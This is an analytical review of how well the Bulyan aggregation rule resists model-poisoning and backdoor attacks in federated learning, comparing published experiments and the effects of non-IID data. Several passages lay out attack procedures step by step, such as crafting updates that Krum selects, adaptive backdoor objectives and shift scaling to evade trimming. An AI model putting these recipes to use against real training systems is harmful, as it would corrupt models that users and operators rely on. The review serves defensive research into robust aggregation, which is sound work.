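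Bulyan's escape and impact ratios in this table should be equal, because there are five attackers and five values to average, but they differ in every row. For ALIE, the experiment with different shifts gives an escape ratio of 73%, close to the calculated 71%, so the 88% is doubtful. The accuracy figures also vary. The same paper's main comparison gives 67.2% for Bulyan under Min-Max, and the three ALIE runs against Bulyan had a standard deviation of 16 points, which is too much variation to show that Bulyan does worse than Multi-Krum against ALIE. The evidence that it does worse than the trimmed mean is stronger, because the gap is 26 points and Baruch and colleagues found the same ranking with a different network.

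### Does Bulyan still prevent the worst outcomes?

Özfatura and colleagues argue that Bulyan gives no consistent improvement over its two parts but prevents a complete collapse when an attack gets past one of them. In their best example, the hybrid attack reduced Multi-Krum's accuracy to 16.3%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Bulyan's accuracy was 31.3% because trimming still limited the shift in each parameter.

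This is a good argument for Bulyan over Multi-Krum, but a weak one for Bulyan over trimming alone. The paper's main comparison covers ten attacks, counting three versions of the hybrid, on clients with similar data. The lowest accuracy under any attack was 14.5% for Multi-Krum, 31.3% for Bulyan and 33.9% for the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean did better than Bulyan against six of the ten attacks. In these tests, protection against collapse seems to come from trimming, and adding Krum did not improve the worst case.

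Krum does help against cruder attacks. When malicious clients reversed the signs of their gradients, Bulyan reached 86.2% and the trimmed mean 80.1%. When they trained on wrong labels, the figures were 85.8% and 78.5%. Operators therefore have some reason to prefer Bulyan if they expect careless attackers or faulty machines, but less if they expect attackers who know the published attacks.

In most of these experiments, the attackers knew the honest updates or could predict them accurately. They do not seem to need this knowledge, since the attacks were about as strong when Özfatura and colleagues let the attackers use only their own clients' data.

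### Attacks built for Krum

An attacker may also design an update to defeat Krum and rely on Bulyan's use of Krum to let it in. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, start from the direction in which training would normally move each parameter, and push it the other way:

1. The attacker records a sign for each parameter, +1 if it would increase in this round and −1 if it would decrease.
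2. It constructs a malicious model by moving every parameter of the current model a distance λ against its sign.
3. It starts with the largest λ that Krum could possibly accept and halves it until Krum would choose the malicious model.
4. The other malicious clients send models almost identical to this one, to support it.

Attackers can lower each other's Krum scores considerably by submitting nearly identical models. With 100 clients and 20 attackers, Krum scores each model on its distance to its 78 nearest neighbours. For a malicious model, 19 of those neighbours are near-copies that add almost nothing to its score, so it has to be reasonably close to only 59 honest models.

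On MNIST, when clients' data differed somewhat, this attack raised the error of a neural network trained with Krum from 11% to 77%. An attacker that knew only the data and models of its own clients still raised the error to 75%.

Fang and colleagues report that attacks built for Krum transfer to Bulyan, because Bulyan selects its updates with Krum. Their main experiments leave Bulyan out because it runs Krum many times per round, which makes it slow. The transfer is unlikely to be complete, because the attack moves every parameter by the same distance λ, no matter how closely the honest clients agree on it. Trimming should remove the malicious values for parameters on which the honest clients agree closely and keep the rest. ALIE avoids this problem by scaling each shift to the spread of the honest clients' values for that parameter.

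### An attacker that adjusts to the server's response

All these attacks need an estimate of how much honest clients' updates vary. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) shows that an attacker can instead find the filter's limits by trial and error, without knowing which rule the server uses. The paper's attack, CHAMP, plants a backdoor and needs only one malicious client.

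After every round, the server sends the new model to all clients. The attacker checks whether its own last update left traces in this model. It trains six small reference models on its own data, three with some backdoored examples and three without. It then uses their outputs on triggered inputs to train a classifier that distinguishes the two groups. When applied to the server's model, the classifier gives a number v between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the model is to contain the backdoor.

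The attacker trains its next update to minimise

(error on the backdoor task) + α · (distance from the server's last model),

where α is 1 minus the average of v over the last few rounds. If the server seems to be rejecting the updates, α rises and the attacker stays closer to the current model. Once the server seems to accept them, α falls and the attacker pushes harder.

McGaughey and colleagues tested this on Bulyan with ten clients, one of them malicious, all holding similar data. The trigger was a 3 × 3-pixel white square in the corner of an image. They compared the results with those of an ordinary backdoor attack, in which the malicious client trains on triggered images but doesn't try to evade the filter.

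| Dataset | Backdoor accuracy, ordinary attack | Backdoor accuracy, CHAMP | Clean accuracy, ordinary attack | Clean accuracy, CHAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 82.1% | 60.0% | 57.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 89.4% |

Bulyan stopped the ordinary attack almost completely, so the adaptation accounts for nearly all of CHAMP's success. The result depended on how the attacker measured distance. On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy was 79.1% with Euclidean distance, which Krum also uses. It was 82.1% with the Huber loss, a similar measure that gives less weight to large differences, but only 3.6% with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two updates. The table uses the best of the three measures for each case, and an attacker who didn't know the server's rule might choose a less effective one. The attack was also slow. Halfway through the 100 rounds of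 training on CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy was only 18.1%.

The version of Bulyan in this test may have been easier to poison than the original. With ten clients and f = 1, the original selects eight updates and averages six values for each model parameter. McGaughey and colleagues set m to 3 for both Multi-Krum and Bulyan. In Multi-Krum, m is the number of updates the server selects. If it means the same in their Bulyan, a selected malicious update is one of three instead of one of eight. The experiment is still good evidence that a single client can adapt to get past Krum's selection, but the 82% may not apply to a server that follows the original algorithm.

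## Do backdoors survive Bulyan in experiments?

Published tests report backdoor accuracies under Bulyan from 0% to 99.9%, even when clients hold similar data. Attacks mostly fail when the attacker just trains on triggered images and sends the resulting update unchanged. Attackers have often succeeded by keeping their updates close to the honest ones, or by tuning the trigger as well as the update, including in a network with exactly 4f + 3 clients.

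### A backdoor at the minimum number of clients

Baruch and colleagues tested a backdoor version of their small-shift attack with 51 clients, 12 of them malicious. All 51 took part in every round, so n was exactly 4f + 3 throughout. The attacker saw only its own clients' data. In each round it did the following:

1. It used its 12 clients to estimate the average μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values for each parameter.
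2. Starting from those averages, it trained a model on images with the trigger. The training minimised α · (error on the backdoor task) + (1 − α) · Σ ((new value − old value) / zσ)², where the sum runs over all parameters.
3. It clipped every parameter to the range μ ± zσ.
4. All 12 malicious clients sent the result.

The second term in step 2 is small while a parameter stays within zσ of its old value, and grows quickly beyond that. Baruch and colleagues set both α and z to 0.2. A shift of 0.2σ is much smaller than the 1σ to 1.5σ they used to ruin models. The trigger was a bright square of 5 × 5 pixels in the corner of an image, and the attacker wanted the model to label every image with that square as class 0.

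| Rule | Attackers' largest share of the result | Backdoor accuracy, MNIST | Backdoor accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 24% | 36.9% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 44% | 100% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 100% | 99.9% | 84.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 100% | 100% | 95.1% | 52.5% |

The way each rule averages updates determines the shares in the second column. In a plain average, the 12 malicious clients out of 51 have 24% of the weight, so if they all shift a parameter by 0.2σ, the result moves by only 0.05σ. The trimmed mean in this test averages the 27 values nearest the median, which can include all 12 malicious ones.

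Under Bulyan, the full 0.2σ shift reaches the model. With a shift this small, Krum picks all 12 malicious updates. The median is almost always the value these updates share, so the server averages three copies of it.

The plain average resisted the backdoor best because it diluted the attack, as it had when the aim was only to lower accuracy. Its 7.3% backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about what a model without a backdoor would score. But dilution only helps if the attacker keeps the shift small, and an attacker has no reason to do that when the server uses a plain average. When Baruch and colleagues raised z to 1 and α to 0.5 on MNIST, the plain average reached 100% backdoor accuracy with 95.6% clean accuracy. A shift of 1σ from 24% of clients moves the average by 0.24σ, slightly more than the 0.2σ that got through Bulyan in the first experiment. An attacker can move the average much further,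 since a single client can set it to any value.

The plain average also failed against a smaller backdoor at the original setting of 0.2. The attacker picked one training image and a wrong label for it, and the models gave the image that label more than 95% of the time, whichever rule the server used. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 58.4% with the plain average and 54.2% with Bulyan.

In the pixel-pattern test, Bulyan's clean accuracy was 51.9%, compared with 59.6% for a plain average without an attack. The backdoor may not account for the whole drop, because Bulyan's output is noisier than a plain average even without an attack, and Baruch and colleagues don't report its accuracy in that case. They argue that someone running a server to train a model for a new task wouldn't know what accuracy to expect and so wouldn't notice the drop. On MNIST the drop was much smaller, from 96.1% to 95.3%.

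### Four newer attacks

Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, tested Bulyan against four backdoor attacks from 2023 and 2024:

- A3FL optimises the trigger as well as the model. In each round it predicts how the global model will move, then adjusts the trigger pattern so that it would work even if the server trained the model to ignore it.
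- Chameleon trains the model to represent triggered images much as it represents real images of the target class, so that later training is less likely to erase the backdoor.
- DarkFed is meant for attackers who have no data for the task. They train on synthetic images, some with triggers, and keep the model's outputs on them similar to those of the global model.
- FCBA cuts the trigger into four pieces, and each malicious client trains on a different combination of them.

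The experiments used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients whose data differed mildly. Ten clients were malicious, and the server sampled ten of the 100 at random in each round. The attack began when the model was close to its final accuracy and lasted 100 rounds, followed by 1,000 rounds without an attack.

The next table gives results with the training settings from the papers that introduced the attacks. The "after" columns show averages over the attack-free rounds. A model without a backdoor would score about 10%, because there are ten classes.

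| Attack | Plain average, during attack | Plain average, after | Bulyan, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 95.6% | 74.5% | 40.6% |
| Chameleon | 72.3% | 40.1% | 9.5% |
| DarkFed | 22.4% | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| FCBA | 52.6% | 35.8% | 9.8% |

Under Bulyan, three of the attacks had success rates near chance even while they were under way: Chameleon at 9.5%, DarkFed at 11.2% and FCBA at 9.6%. The Chameleon result is the strongest evidence for Bulyan, because that attack reached 72.3% with a plain average and 29.3% with Multi-Krum. Krum also stopped it, but clean accuracy was 75.4% with Krum and 88.4% with Bulyan. DarkFed was weak even without a defence, so its failure is little evidence for Bulyan.

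FCBA enlarges the malicious updates, and in this test it damaged the model as well as planting a backdoor. Clean accuracy during the attack was 63.3% with a plain average, 14.2% with Multi-Krum and 80.6% with Bulyan. The attack normally needs 14 malicious clients, one for each combination of pieces. Lachnit and Karame had only ten, so each malicious client picked a combination at random. This change made little difference when they checked it without a defence.

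A3FL got through. Backdoor accuracy was still above 50% as late as 51 rounds after the attack had stopped.

Lachnit and Karame don't report the f they used, so it isn't certain that every round met Bulyan's requirement of n ≥ 4f + 3. With ten clients per round, f can be at most 1. If the server draws those ten from a pool of 100 that includes ten malicious clients, about 26% of the attack rounds have two or more malicious clients, and Bulyan's guarantee doesn't apply in those rounds. That may have helped A3FL, but it can't fully explain A3FL's success, because the other three attacks had the same advantage and failed.

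### What changed when honest clients trained differently

Lachnit and Karame argue that papers on backdoors choose honest clients' training settings carelessly, which makes the attacks look stronger than they are. They searched for settings that kept backdoor accuracy low without much loss of clean accuracy. They recommend a learning rate that starts at 0.15 and shrinks by 0.1% per round, with each client making ten passes over its data per round in batches of 32 images. In the four attack papers, honest clients made two passes in batches of 64.

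They also let the attackers adapt. A "greedy" attacker chose each setting separately, using the values that had worked best in earlier experiments. A stronger attacker used an evolutionary algorithm to search all its settings jointly. The table shows the stronger attacker's results during the attack, with honest clients using the recommended settings.

| Attack | Backdoor accuracy, plain average | Backdoor accuracy, Bulyan | Clean accuracy, plain average | Clean accuracy, Bulyan |
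|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 85.3% | 86.6% | 79.8% | 81.3% |
| Chameleon | 12.3% | 27.3% | 84.7% | 82.1% |
| DarkFed | 16.7% | 11.4% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
| FCBA | 3.4% | 9.6% | 11.6% | 81.5% |

Against A3FL, Bulyan was no better than plain averaging. Against Chameleon it was worse, with a backdoor accuracy of 27.3%, compared with 12.3% under plain averaging. With the original settings and attacker, Bulyan had done far better, at 9.5% compared with 72.3%. Lachnit and Karame changed the honest clients and the attacker at the same time, so it's unclear which change caused the rise under Bulyan.

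Weaker dilution may explain why Bulyan did worse than plain averaging in the 2019 test. If f was 1, Bulyan averaged six values for each parameter, so a malicious value that survived both filters had a weight of one sixth, compared with one tenth in a plain average of ten clients.

Under plain averaging, FCBA's backdoor accuracy was low, but clean accuracy was only 11.6%. The model was guessing, so this result doesn't show that averaging stops the backdoor. Bulyan kept the backdoor out without breaking the model, which is the strongest evidence in these tests for using it.

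Under Bulyan, A3FL reached 86.6% with the stronger attacker but only 29.6% with the greedy one. Lachnit and Karame describe the greedy attacker as a close approximation of the stronger one, but testing A3FL with the greedy attacker alone would have made Bulyan look fairly effective. They also conclude that Bulyan is more effective than papers usually report. Their results support this for Chameleon and FCBA at the original settings, but not for A3FL with a well-tuned attacker.

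A real attacker might struggle to match the 86.6%. The evolutionary search has to test each combination of settings, so the attacker would need a realistic simulation of the whole system or many chances to probe the real one.

The recommended settings also reduced clean accuracy under Bulyan. It fell from 88.4% to 82.1% during the Chameleon attack and from 85.2% to 81.3% during A3FL.

Lachnit and Karame give one figure for each case, without a range over repeated runs, and results can vary widely between runs. *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a study of intrusion detection in oilfield networks, reports ten runs of one backdoor attack against Multi-Krum that differed only in the random seed. The backdoor succeeded completely in five runs and failed almost completely in the other five. Bulyan's first filter ranks updates by the same score as Multi-Krum, so its results could vary just as much.

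### The kind of trigger

Defences block a backdoor more easily when its trigger is a fixed patch of pixels than when the attacker optimises the trigger. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences in federated learning, provides the best comparison. It covers Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean but not Bulyan. The figures below are for CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and ten sampled per round. The clients' datasets differed from each other somewhat more than in Lachnit and Karame's tests.

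| Trigger | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Krum | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2% | 82.6% | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Edge cases (rare natural images) | 46.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% | 35.4% |
| A3FL (optimised patch) | 96.9% | 100% | 31.9% | 60.5% |
| IBA (a different pattern for each image) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, which no real server would know. The A3FL backdoor attack still reached 60.5% against it.

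Backdoor accuracy can be high even when the attacker hasn't changed the model. IBA's patterns fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any malicious client had sent a poisoned update. The patterns work partly as adversarial examples, which no rule for combining updates can prevent. A3FL also optimises its trigger against the current model, so part of its 86.6% under Bulyan may have the same cause. Lachnit and Karame's results don't show how much. Backdoor accuracy fell sharply once the attack stopped, but the attacker also stopped adjusting the trigger then, so the drop could have come from the model losing the backdoor or from the trigger no longer matching the model.

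Another reason to treat the A3FL figures with caution is that Dao and colleagues found an error in the attack's official code, which let triggered images take pixel values that no real image could have. The attack became much less effective when they fixed the error. Lachnit and Karame list the changes they made to the other three attacks but none to A3FL, so they may have run A3FL with the error.

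A smaller trigger may also be easier to get past Bulyan's selection step. Tijani and colleagues tested Bulyan with 12 clients per round, f = 2 and IID data. With a one-pixel trigger, Bulyan selected a malicious client in 24 of 90 rounds. With a nine-pixel trigger it did so in five of 90 rounds, and with two attacks that only changed labels it never did. Krum and Multi-Krum selected no malicious clients in any of these tests, but they also selected far fewer updates per round. Krum took one, Multi-Krum three of ten and Bulyan six of 12. A malicious update that Bulyan selects still has to pass the trimming, which in this setup drops four of the six values for each parameter.

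The triggers in most of these tests look artificial. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, instead used an image-editing model to add plausible objects, such as sunglasses on a face or a small blue symbol above a stop sign. They report high backdoor accuracy against the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and two newer defences, and argue that tests with corner patches overstate how well defences work. They did not test Bulyan. Their attack also keeps each malicious update close to the global model, so the trigger's natural look may not be what got the attack past the filters.

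### One round or many

An attacker who takes part in only one round must greatly enlarge their update for the backdoor to survive averaging, but one who takes part in many rounds can send ordinary-sized updates and let the effect build up. The two approaches expose opposite weaknesses in the rules that Bulyan combines.

Dao and colleagues tested both approaches with the fixed patch on CIFAR-10. When the attack was spread over many rounds, backdoor accuracy reached 5.1% under Krum and 82.6% under the trimmed mean. When the attack used enlarged updates in a single round, it reached 75.8% under Krum and 0.8% under the trimmed mean. The results fit what each filter is meant to catch, since Krum rejects updates that are unusual as a whole and trimming removes extreme values.

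Bulyan should stop both attacks, since an update has to pass both filters. This is the best reason to expect Bulyan to do better than either part alone against simple backdoors, but Dao and colleagues did not test it. Bulyan did not consistently do better than its parts against the more careful attacks that Özfatura and colleagues tried.

Dao and colleagues attribute Krum's failure in the single-round test to the enlarged updates lying close together. Such closeness should defeat Krum only if the round contained more attackers than Krum was set to tolerate, and Bulyan gives no guarantee in such a round either.

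### How many attackers take part

In the 2019 test, attackers made up 24% of clients in every round. In Lachnit and Karame's test, they averaged 10%, and about a third of rounds had no malicious client. Bulyan's settings widen the gap. Malicious values can fill the entire final average in the 2019 network, while a single attacker in the later network can supply only one of the six values averaged if f was 1. The later network is therefore a much harder target, which helps explain why Chameleon and FCBA failed there while a simple corner square succeeded in the 2019 test.

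Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, compared one malicious client in 100 with four in 100, using the same trigger and combining the clients' updates by plain averaging. Backdoor accuracy was higher with four in every run, by between 7.5 and 64.6 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset, the model and when they measured it.

FCBA may have looked stronger in its original paper than in Lachnit and Karame's test because it had more malicious clients. In Lachnit and Karame's test, it had an average of one per round. Lian and colleagues tested a similar attack on CIFAR-10 and found that going from one malicious client to 14 raised backdoor accuracy by 48.7 points at the end of the attack, while splitting the trigger among the 14 added only 1.0 point.

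Lian and colleagues tested Multi-Krum but not Bulyan. When four malicious clients all used the full trigger on CIFAR-10 and did nothing to disguise their updates, Multi-Krum accepted about 5% of the malicious updates, and backdoor accuracy was 9.4% at the end of the attack.

### The honest clients' learning rate

Honest clients resist a backdoor simply by continuing to train, and a higher learning rate makes each of their updates count for more. Lachnit and Karame illustrate this for plain averaging. Let a be the malicious share of clients, η the honest learning rate and βη the malicious one. If the two groups' gradients have the same length and point in opposite directions, the attackers win the round when

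a · βη > (1 − a) · η, or β > (1 − a)/a.

With 10% of clients malicious, the attackers need a learning rate more than nine times that of the honest clients. If the honest clients double their learning rate, the attackers have to double theirs too, and larger malicious updates are more likely to damage the model.

This affects some real attacks much more than others. With no defence, raising the honest clients' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered Chameleon's best backdoor accuracy by about 52 percentage points, but A3FL's by only about 4. Retuning also did least to stop A3FL under Bulyan.

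The original A3FL experiments were especially easy for the attacker because the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept that rate constant at 0.02, backdoor accuracy after the attack fell by about 42% and the backdoor faded up to 79% sooner, but clean accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%.

With Bulyan, a higher learning rate for honest clients may also help the attacker. It tends to spread the honest updates further apart, and both filters compare a malicious update against that spread. This could partly explain why Chameleon did better under Bulyan after the retuning, but no experiment has isolated the effect.

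### What the attacker knows

None of the attacks that got past Bulyan in these tests required the attacker to see honest clients' updates. The adaptive attack by McGaughey and colleagues used only feedback from the published model, and it raised backdoor accuracy by an average of 47 points across nine robust rules and two datasets.

An attacker can also use an honestly trained model to make its backdoored model harder to filter out. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*, used images unrelated to the main task as triggers, such as handwritten digits shown to a model trained on CIFAR-10. When malicious clients trained on these images without further precautions, Multi-Krum filtered out most of their updates. In a second version, each malicious client first trained an honest model on its clean data, then trained the backdoored model to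 stay close to it in distance and direction. Backdoor accuracy against Multi-Krum rose to nearly 100%.

An attacker can also benefit from knowing which rule the server uses. *Bypassing Krum* (2026) describes an attack in which the malicious client's training objective includes an approximation of Krum's selection criterion.

| Rule | Enlarged backdoor update | Update trained to win Krum's selection |
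|---|---|---|
| Krum | 7.9% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 5.4% | 99.7% |

The paper covers Krum and Multi-Krum rather than Bulyan. Bulyan would probably select an update trained this way, but its trimming could still remove the update's values for some parameters. How much of the backdoor would remain depends on whether it relies on a few large changes or many small ones, and the Krum results don't show which.

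These comparisons explain much of the disagreement between papers. Low backdoor accuracy against an attacker who doesn't try to evade the filter shows that the filter stops careless attackers, but it is weak evidence that the filter would stop one who trains to evade it. In several of these tests, backdoor accuracy for the same trigger rose from under 10% to over 80% when the attacker trained that way.

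### After the attack stops

A backdoor usually fades once malicious updates stop, because honest training overwrites it. Researchers measure its lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack during which backdoor accuracy stays above some threshold, usually 50%.

A3FL's backdoor faded much sooner under Bulyan than under plain averaging. With the original settings, its lifespan was 51 rounds under Bulyan and the full 1,000 rounds of the test under plain averaging. With the recommended settings and the stronger attacker, backdoor accuracy under Bulyan was 86.6% during the attack but averaged 19.6% over the following 1,000 rounds, and the lifespan was three rounds. Chameleon, which is designed to last, had a lifespan of 312 rounds under plain averaging with the original settings. Under Bulyan its lifespan was zero, even in the test where its backdoor accuracy reached 27.3%, because it never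 passed the threshold.

The retuning therefore did more to make backdoors fade than to keep them out of the model. The same pattern appeared with plain averaging, so backdoors faded faster mainly because of the honest clients' training, not because of Bulyan.

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on how much of the combined update the server applies in each round. Dao and colleagues varied this amount while using a plain average to combine updates. Larger steps made the backdoor enter the model faster but also disappear faster. The same attack against the same rule can therefore last longer in one experiment than in another.

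Of the 19 studies of coordinated backdoors that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 report no period without malicious updates, so they don't measure how long a backdoor lasts after the attackers stop. Baruch and colleagues' attackers also stayed active throughout training, and the server kept the model with the best clean accuracy, so the 84.3% on CIFAR-10 doesn't show how long the backdoor would have lasted.

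A backdoor's short lifespan protects users only if the backdoor fades before the server releases the model. A backdoor that fades in three rounds does little harm if training continues for hundreds of rounds after the attackers leave. But if the attackers can stay until the end of training, the released model contains the backdoor at full strength. A server that can't identify malicious clients can't tell whether they have left.

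## What happens when clients' data differ?

Bulyan discards updates that lie far from the others. This works best when the clients' data are IID (independent and identically distributed), because honest updates then differ only by chance. In real federated systems, each phone holds its owner's messages and each hospital its own patients' records, so the data are non-IID and honest updates are more spread out. This makes malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones, and it causes the server to repeatedly discard updates from honest clients whose data are unusual.

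### Why malicious updates score better

An honest update differs from the honest average partly because the client drew a random sample of its data, and partly because its data differ from other clients'. If the first source adds σ² to the squared distance from the average and the second adds ζ², the squared distance between two honest updates is typically 2(σ² + ζ²). Clients can reduce σ² by using larger samples, which is how Bulyan came close to plain averaging in the 2018 tests. Larger samples don't reduce ζ², as Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. Longer local training moves honest updates further apart, because each client's model adapts more to its own data. The experiments in *SparseFed* therefore limited clients to one pass over their data per round, to give Krum and Bulyan their best chance.

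Suppose 2 of 11 clients are malicious (f = 2), and both send the true average plus a shift of length 3. Suppose also that σ² = 1 and that the honest clients' deviations are at right angles to each other and to the shift. The table compares IID data with data for which ζ² = 9.

| | IID data (ζ² = 0) | Non-IID data (ζ² = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between two honest updates | 2 | 20 |
| Squared distance from a malicious update to an honest one | 10 | 19 |
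| Krum score of an honest update (7 neighbours) | 7 × 2 = 14 | 5 × 20 + 2 × 19 = 138 |
| Krum score of a malicious update (7 neighbours) | 0 + 6 × 10 = 60 | 0 + 6 × 19 = 114 |

The malicious updates stand out when the data is IID, but with non-IID data they are closer to the honest updates than the honest updates are to each other, and Krum picks both malicious updates before any honest one. The zero in each malicious score is the distance to the other attacker's identical update. Without it, the malicious score for non-IID data would be 133, only just below the honest score.

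Trimming becomes weaker for the same reason. When the honest values for a parameter are more spread out, a malicious value can be further from the median before the server drops it. The ALIE attack sets its shift in standard deviations of the honest values, so the shift grows with the spread.

### One class per client

*SparseFed* tested Bulyan on three image datasets in an extreme case where each device held images from only one class. The server sampled 100 devices per round, about two of them malicious. The attackers chose 500 test images, assigned them wrong labels, trained on them and all sent the same update. Under every rule, the server also shortened any update that exceeded a length limit. The table shows the share of the 500 images that the model classified with the attackers' labels.

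| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 81.4% | 100% |
| Bulyan | 36.2% | 81.8% | 100% |

On a fourth dataset, of characters by many different writers, training failed under both Bulyan and the trimmed mean.

The paper's explanation is that colluding updates are at distance zero from each other, so Bulyan doesn't eliminate them. This can only be part of the reason, because with 100 clients and f = 2, Krum first counts 96 neighbours, and one identical copy lowers a malicious update's score by only about 1%. The copy is decisive in the last run, because two identical malicious updates would score zero there.

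Which updates Krum chooses matters little with these settings, because Bulyan keeps 96 of the 100. That probably explains why Bulyan did about as well as the trimmed mean. The few malicious values that survived could still have a large effect. Devices with different classes pull the model in different directions and partly cancel out, while the attackers push it the same way in every round.

Bulyan failed in this setting, but the results don't show how much of the failure came from the non-IID data, because the paper doesn't report the same attack on Bulyan with IID data. The number of malicious devices also varied between rounds. If f was 2, about a third of the rounds had more of them than Bulyan's guarantee allows. The attack's success under Bulyan rose from 81.8% to 100% when the length limit didn't shrink along with the learning rate.

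### Milder differences

Özfatura and colleagues ran the same attacks with IID and non-IID data. For the non-IID tests, they kept the same model and number of attackers but divided the images using a Dirichlet distribution, a common way to give clients uneven shares of each class. They set the distribution's parameter α to 1, where smaller values make the shares more uneven. The table shows the model's accuracy.

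| Attack | Bulyan, IID | Bulyan, non-IID | Multi-Krum, non-IID | Trimmed mean, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 86.0% | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| ALIE | 47.1% | 34.7% | 49.7% | 42.1% |
| Hybrid | 31.3% | 9.9% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Min-Sum | 41.1% | 21.6% | 27.2% | 32.5% |
| Min-Max | 67.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 18.0% |
| Reversed gradients | 86.2% | 79.8% | 85.2% | 77.0% |
| Wrong labels | 85.8% | 80.9% | 87.3% | 73.0% |

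When clients' data differed, Bulyan's accuracy under ALIE was 15 points below Multi-Krum's and 7 below the trimmed mean's. The trimmed mean's accuracy fell the most compared with IID data, where it had reached 72.8% and led Bulyan by 26 points. Each figure is an average over three runs, and the standard deviation was 9 points for Multi-Krum and 7 for the trimmed mean, so the ranking of the three rules is uncertain.

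The hybrid attack reduced accuracy under all three rules to the level of random guessing among ten classes. This weakens the argument, based on the IID tests, that Bulyan at least prevents a complete collapse.

Nine of the ten attacks did more damage to Bulyan with non-IID data. The exception was Min-Max, whose distance limit depends on the two honest updates that are furthest apart. With non-IID data, that limit can be so loose that the attacker chooses a shift large enough for Krum to reject. The trimmed mean doesn't check whole updates, and its accuracy fell to 18.0%. This is the best evidence for keeping the Krum stage when data differ, but an attacker can avoid this rejection by using Min-Sum instead.

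Non-IID data don't protect against backdoors either. In *Bypassing Krum*, the attacker trains its update to be selected by Krum, and backdoor accuracy was 99.9% at α = 0.7, 98.0% at α = 0.5 and 98.2% at α = 0.3. These tests used Krum without Bulyan's trimming, and the attack was already too successful for them to show whether uneven data made it easier.

### Honest clients with unusual data

With no attackers and α = 1, Bulyan's accuracy was only 1.6 points lower than with IID data. The cost was much higher when each device held a single class. *SparseFed* reports these accuracies without attackers, on a task with ten classes:

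| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 90.0% |
| Average with length limit | 88.0% |
| Trimmed mean, f = 2 | 80.8% |
| Bulyan, f = 2 | 80.4% |
| Bulyan, f = 10 | 23.5% |
| Krum | 10.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 10.0% |

Noise can't explain the 23.5%, because with f = 10 Bulyan still averages 60 values for each parameter. More likely, trimming removes the values that carry the most information about each class. Suppose ten of the 100 devices hold pictures of cats, and one of the model's weights links a feature to the class "cat". The ten cat devices each send 0.9 for this weight, and the other 90 each send −0.05. The average is 0.045, so plain averaging strengthens the link. With f = 10, trimming removes the ten highest values, including all those from the cat devices, so the result is −0.05 and the server weakens the link. The same can happen for every other class. With f = 2,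 trimming removes only a few of the cat devices' values, so the result is still positive if Krum has selected all ten cat devices.

The selection step can also exclude the same clients repeatedly. With IID data, chance determines which honest updates the server discards, so every client contributes over time. With non-IID data, a client that sends an unusual update in one round will probably send another in the next. Suppose 23 hospitals train a model with f = 5, and three of them treat a disease that the others never see. The original Bulyan discards ten updates per round, and these three hospitals' updates are likely to be among them every time. Even if Krum selects them, trimming drops the ten values furthest from the median. The model may then never learn to recognise the disease, although no hospital is malicious. Krum cannot distinguish a group of up to f similar but unusual honest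 clients from a group of colluding attackers.

In some cases no client is typical. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which about half the clients send +1 and the rest send −1. The average is close to zero, but Krum and the median return +1 or −1. Bulyan has the same problem. With 11 clients and f = 2, it selects seven values and averages the three nearest their median. At least four of the seven are equal, so those three are all the same and the result is always +1 or −1.

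Karimireddy and colleagues also tested Krum and the median on MNIST with 20 honest clients and no attackers. They made each digit rarer than the one before and gave different clients different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%, while all three reached at least 97.7% with IID data. They report that a model with accuracy below 90% here has learned only the two or three most common digits. They did not test Bulyan, but it uses both Krum scores and the median.

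An attacker can make this problem worse without sending anything abnormal. In the *mimic* attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, every malicious client copies the update of one honest client. The server can't distinguish the copies from the original, so a filter that rejects the copies for their content also rejects the honest update. With 25 clients, five of them malicious, and non-IID data in which all digits were equally common, accuracy was 37.3% under Krum and 64.3% under the median, but 92.7% under plain averaging. With IID data, Krum and the median both stayed above 90%. Against Bulyan in a network of this size, the five attackers and the client they copied would send six identical updates. If Krum selected all six, that client's value would be the result for every parameter on which it was the median, because Bulyan would average only the five values closest to the median.

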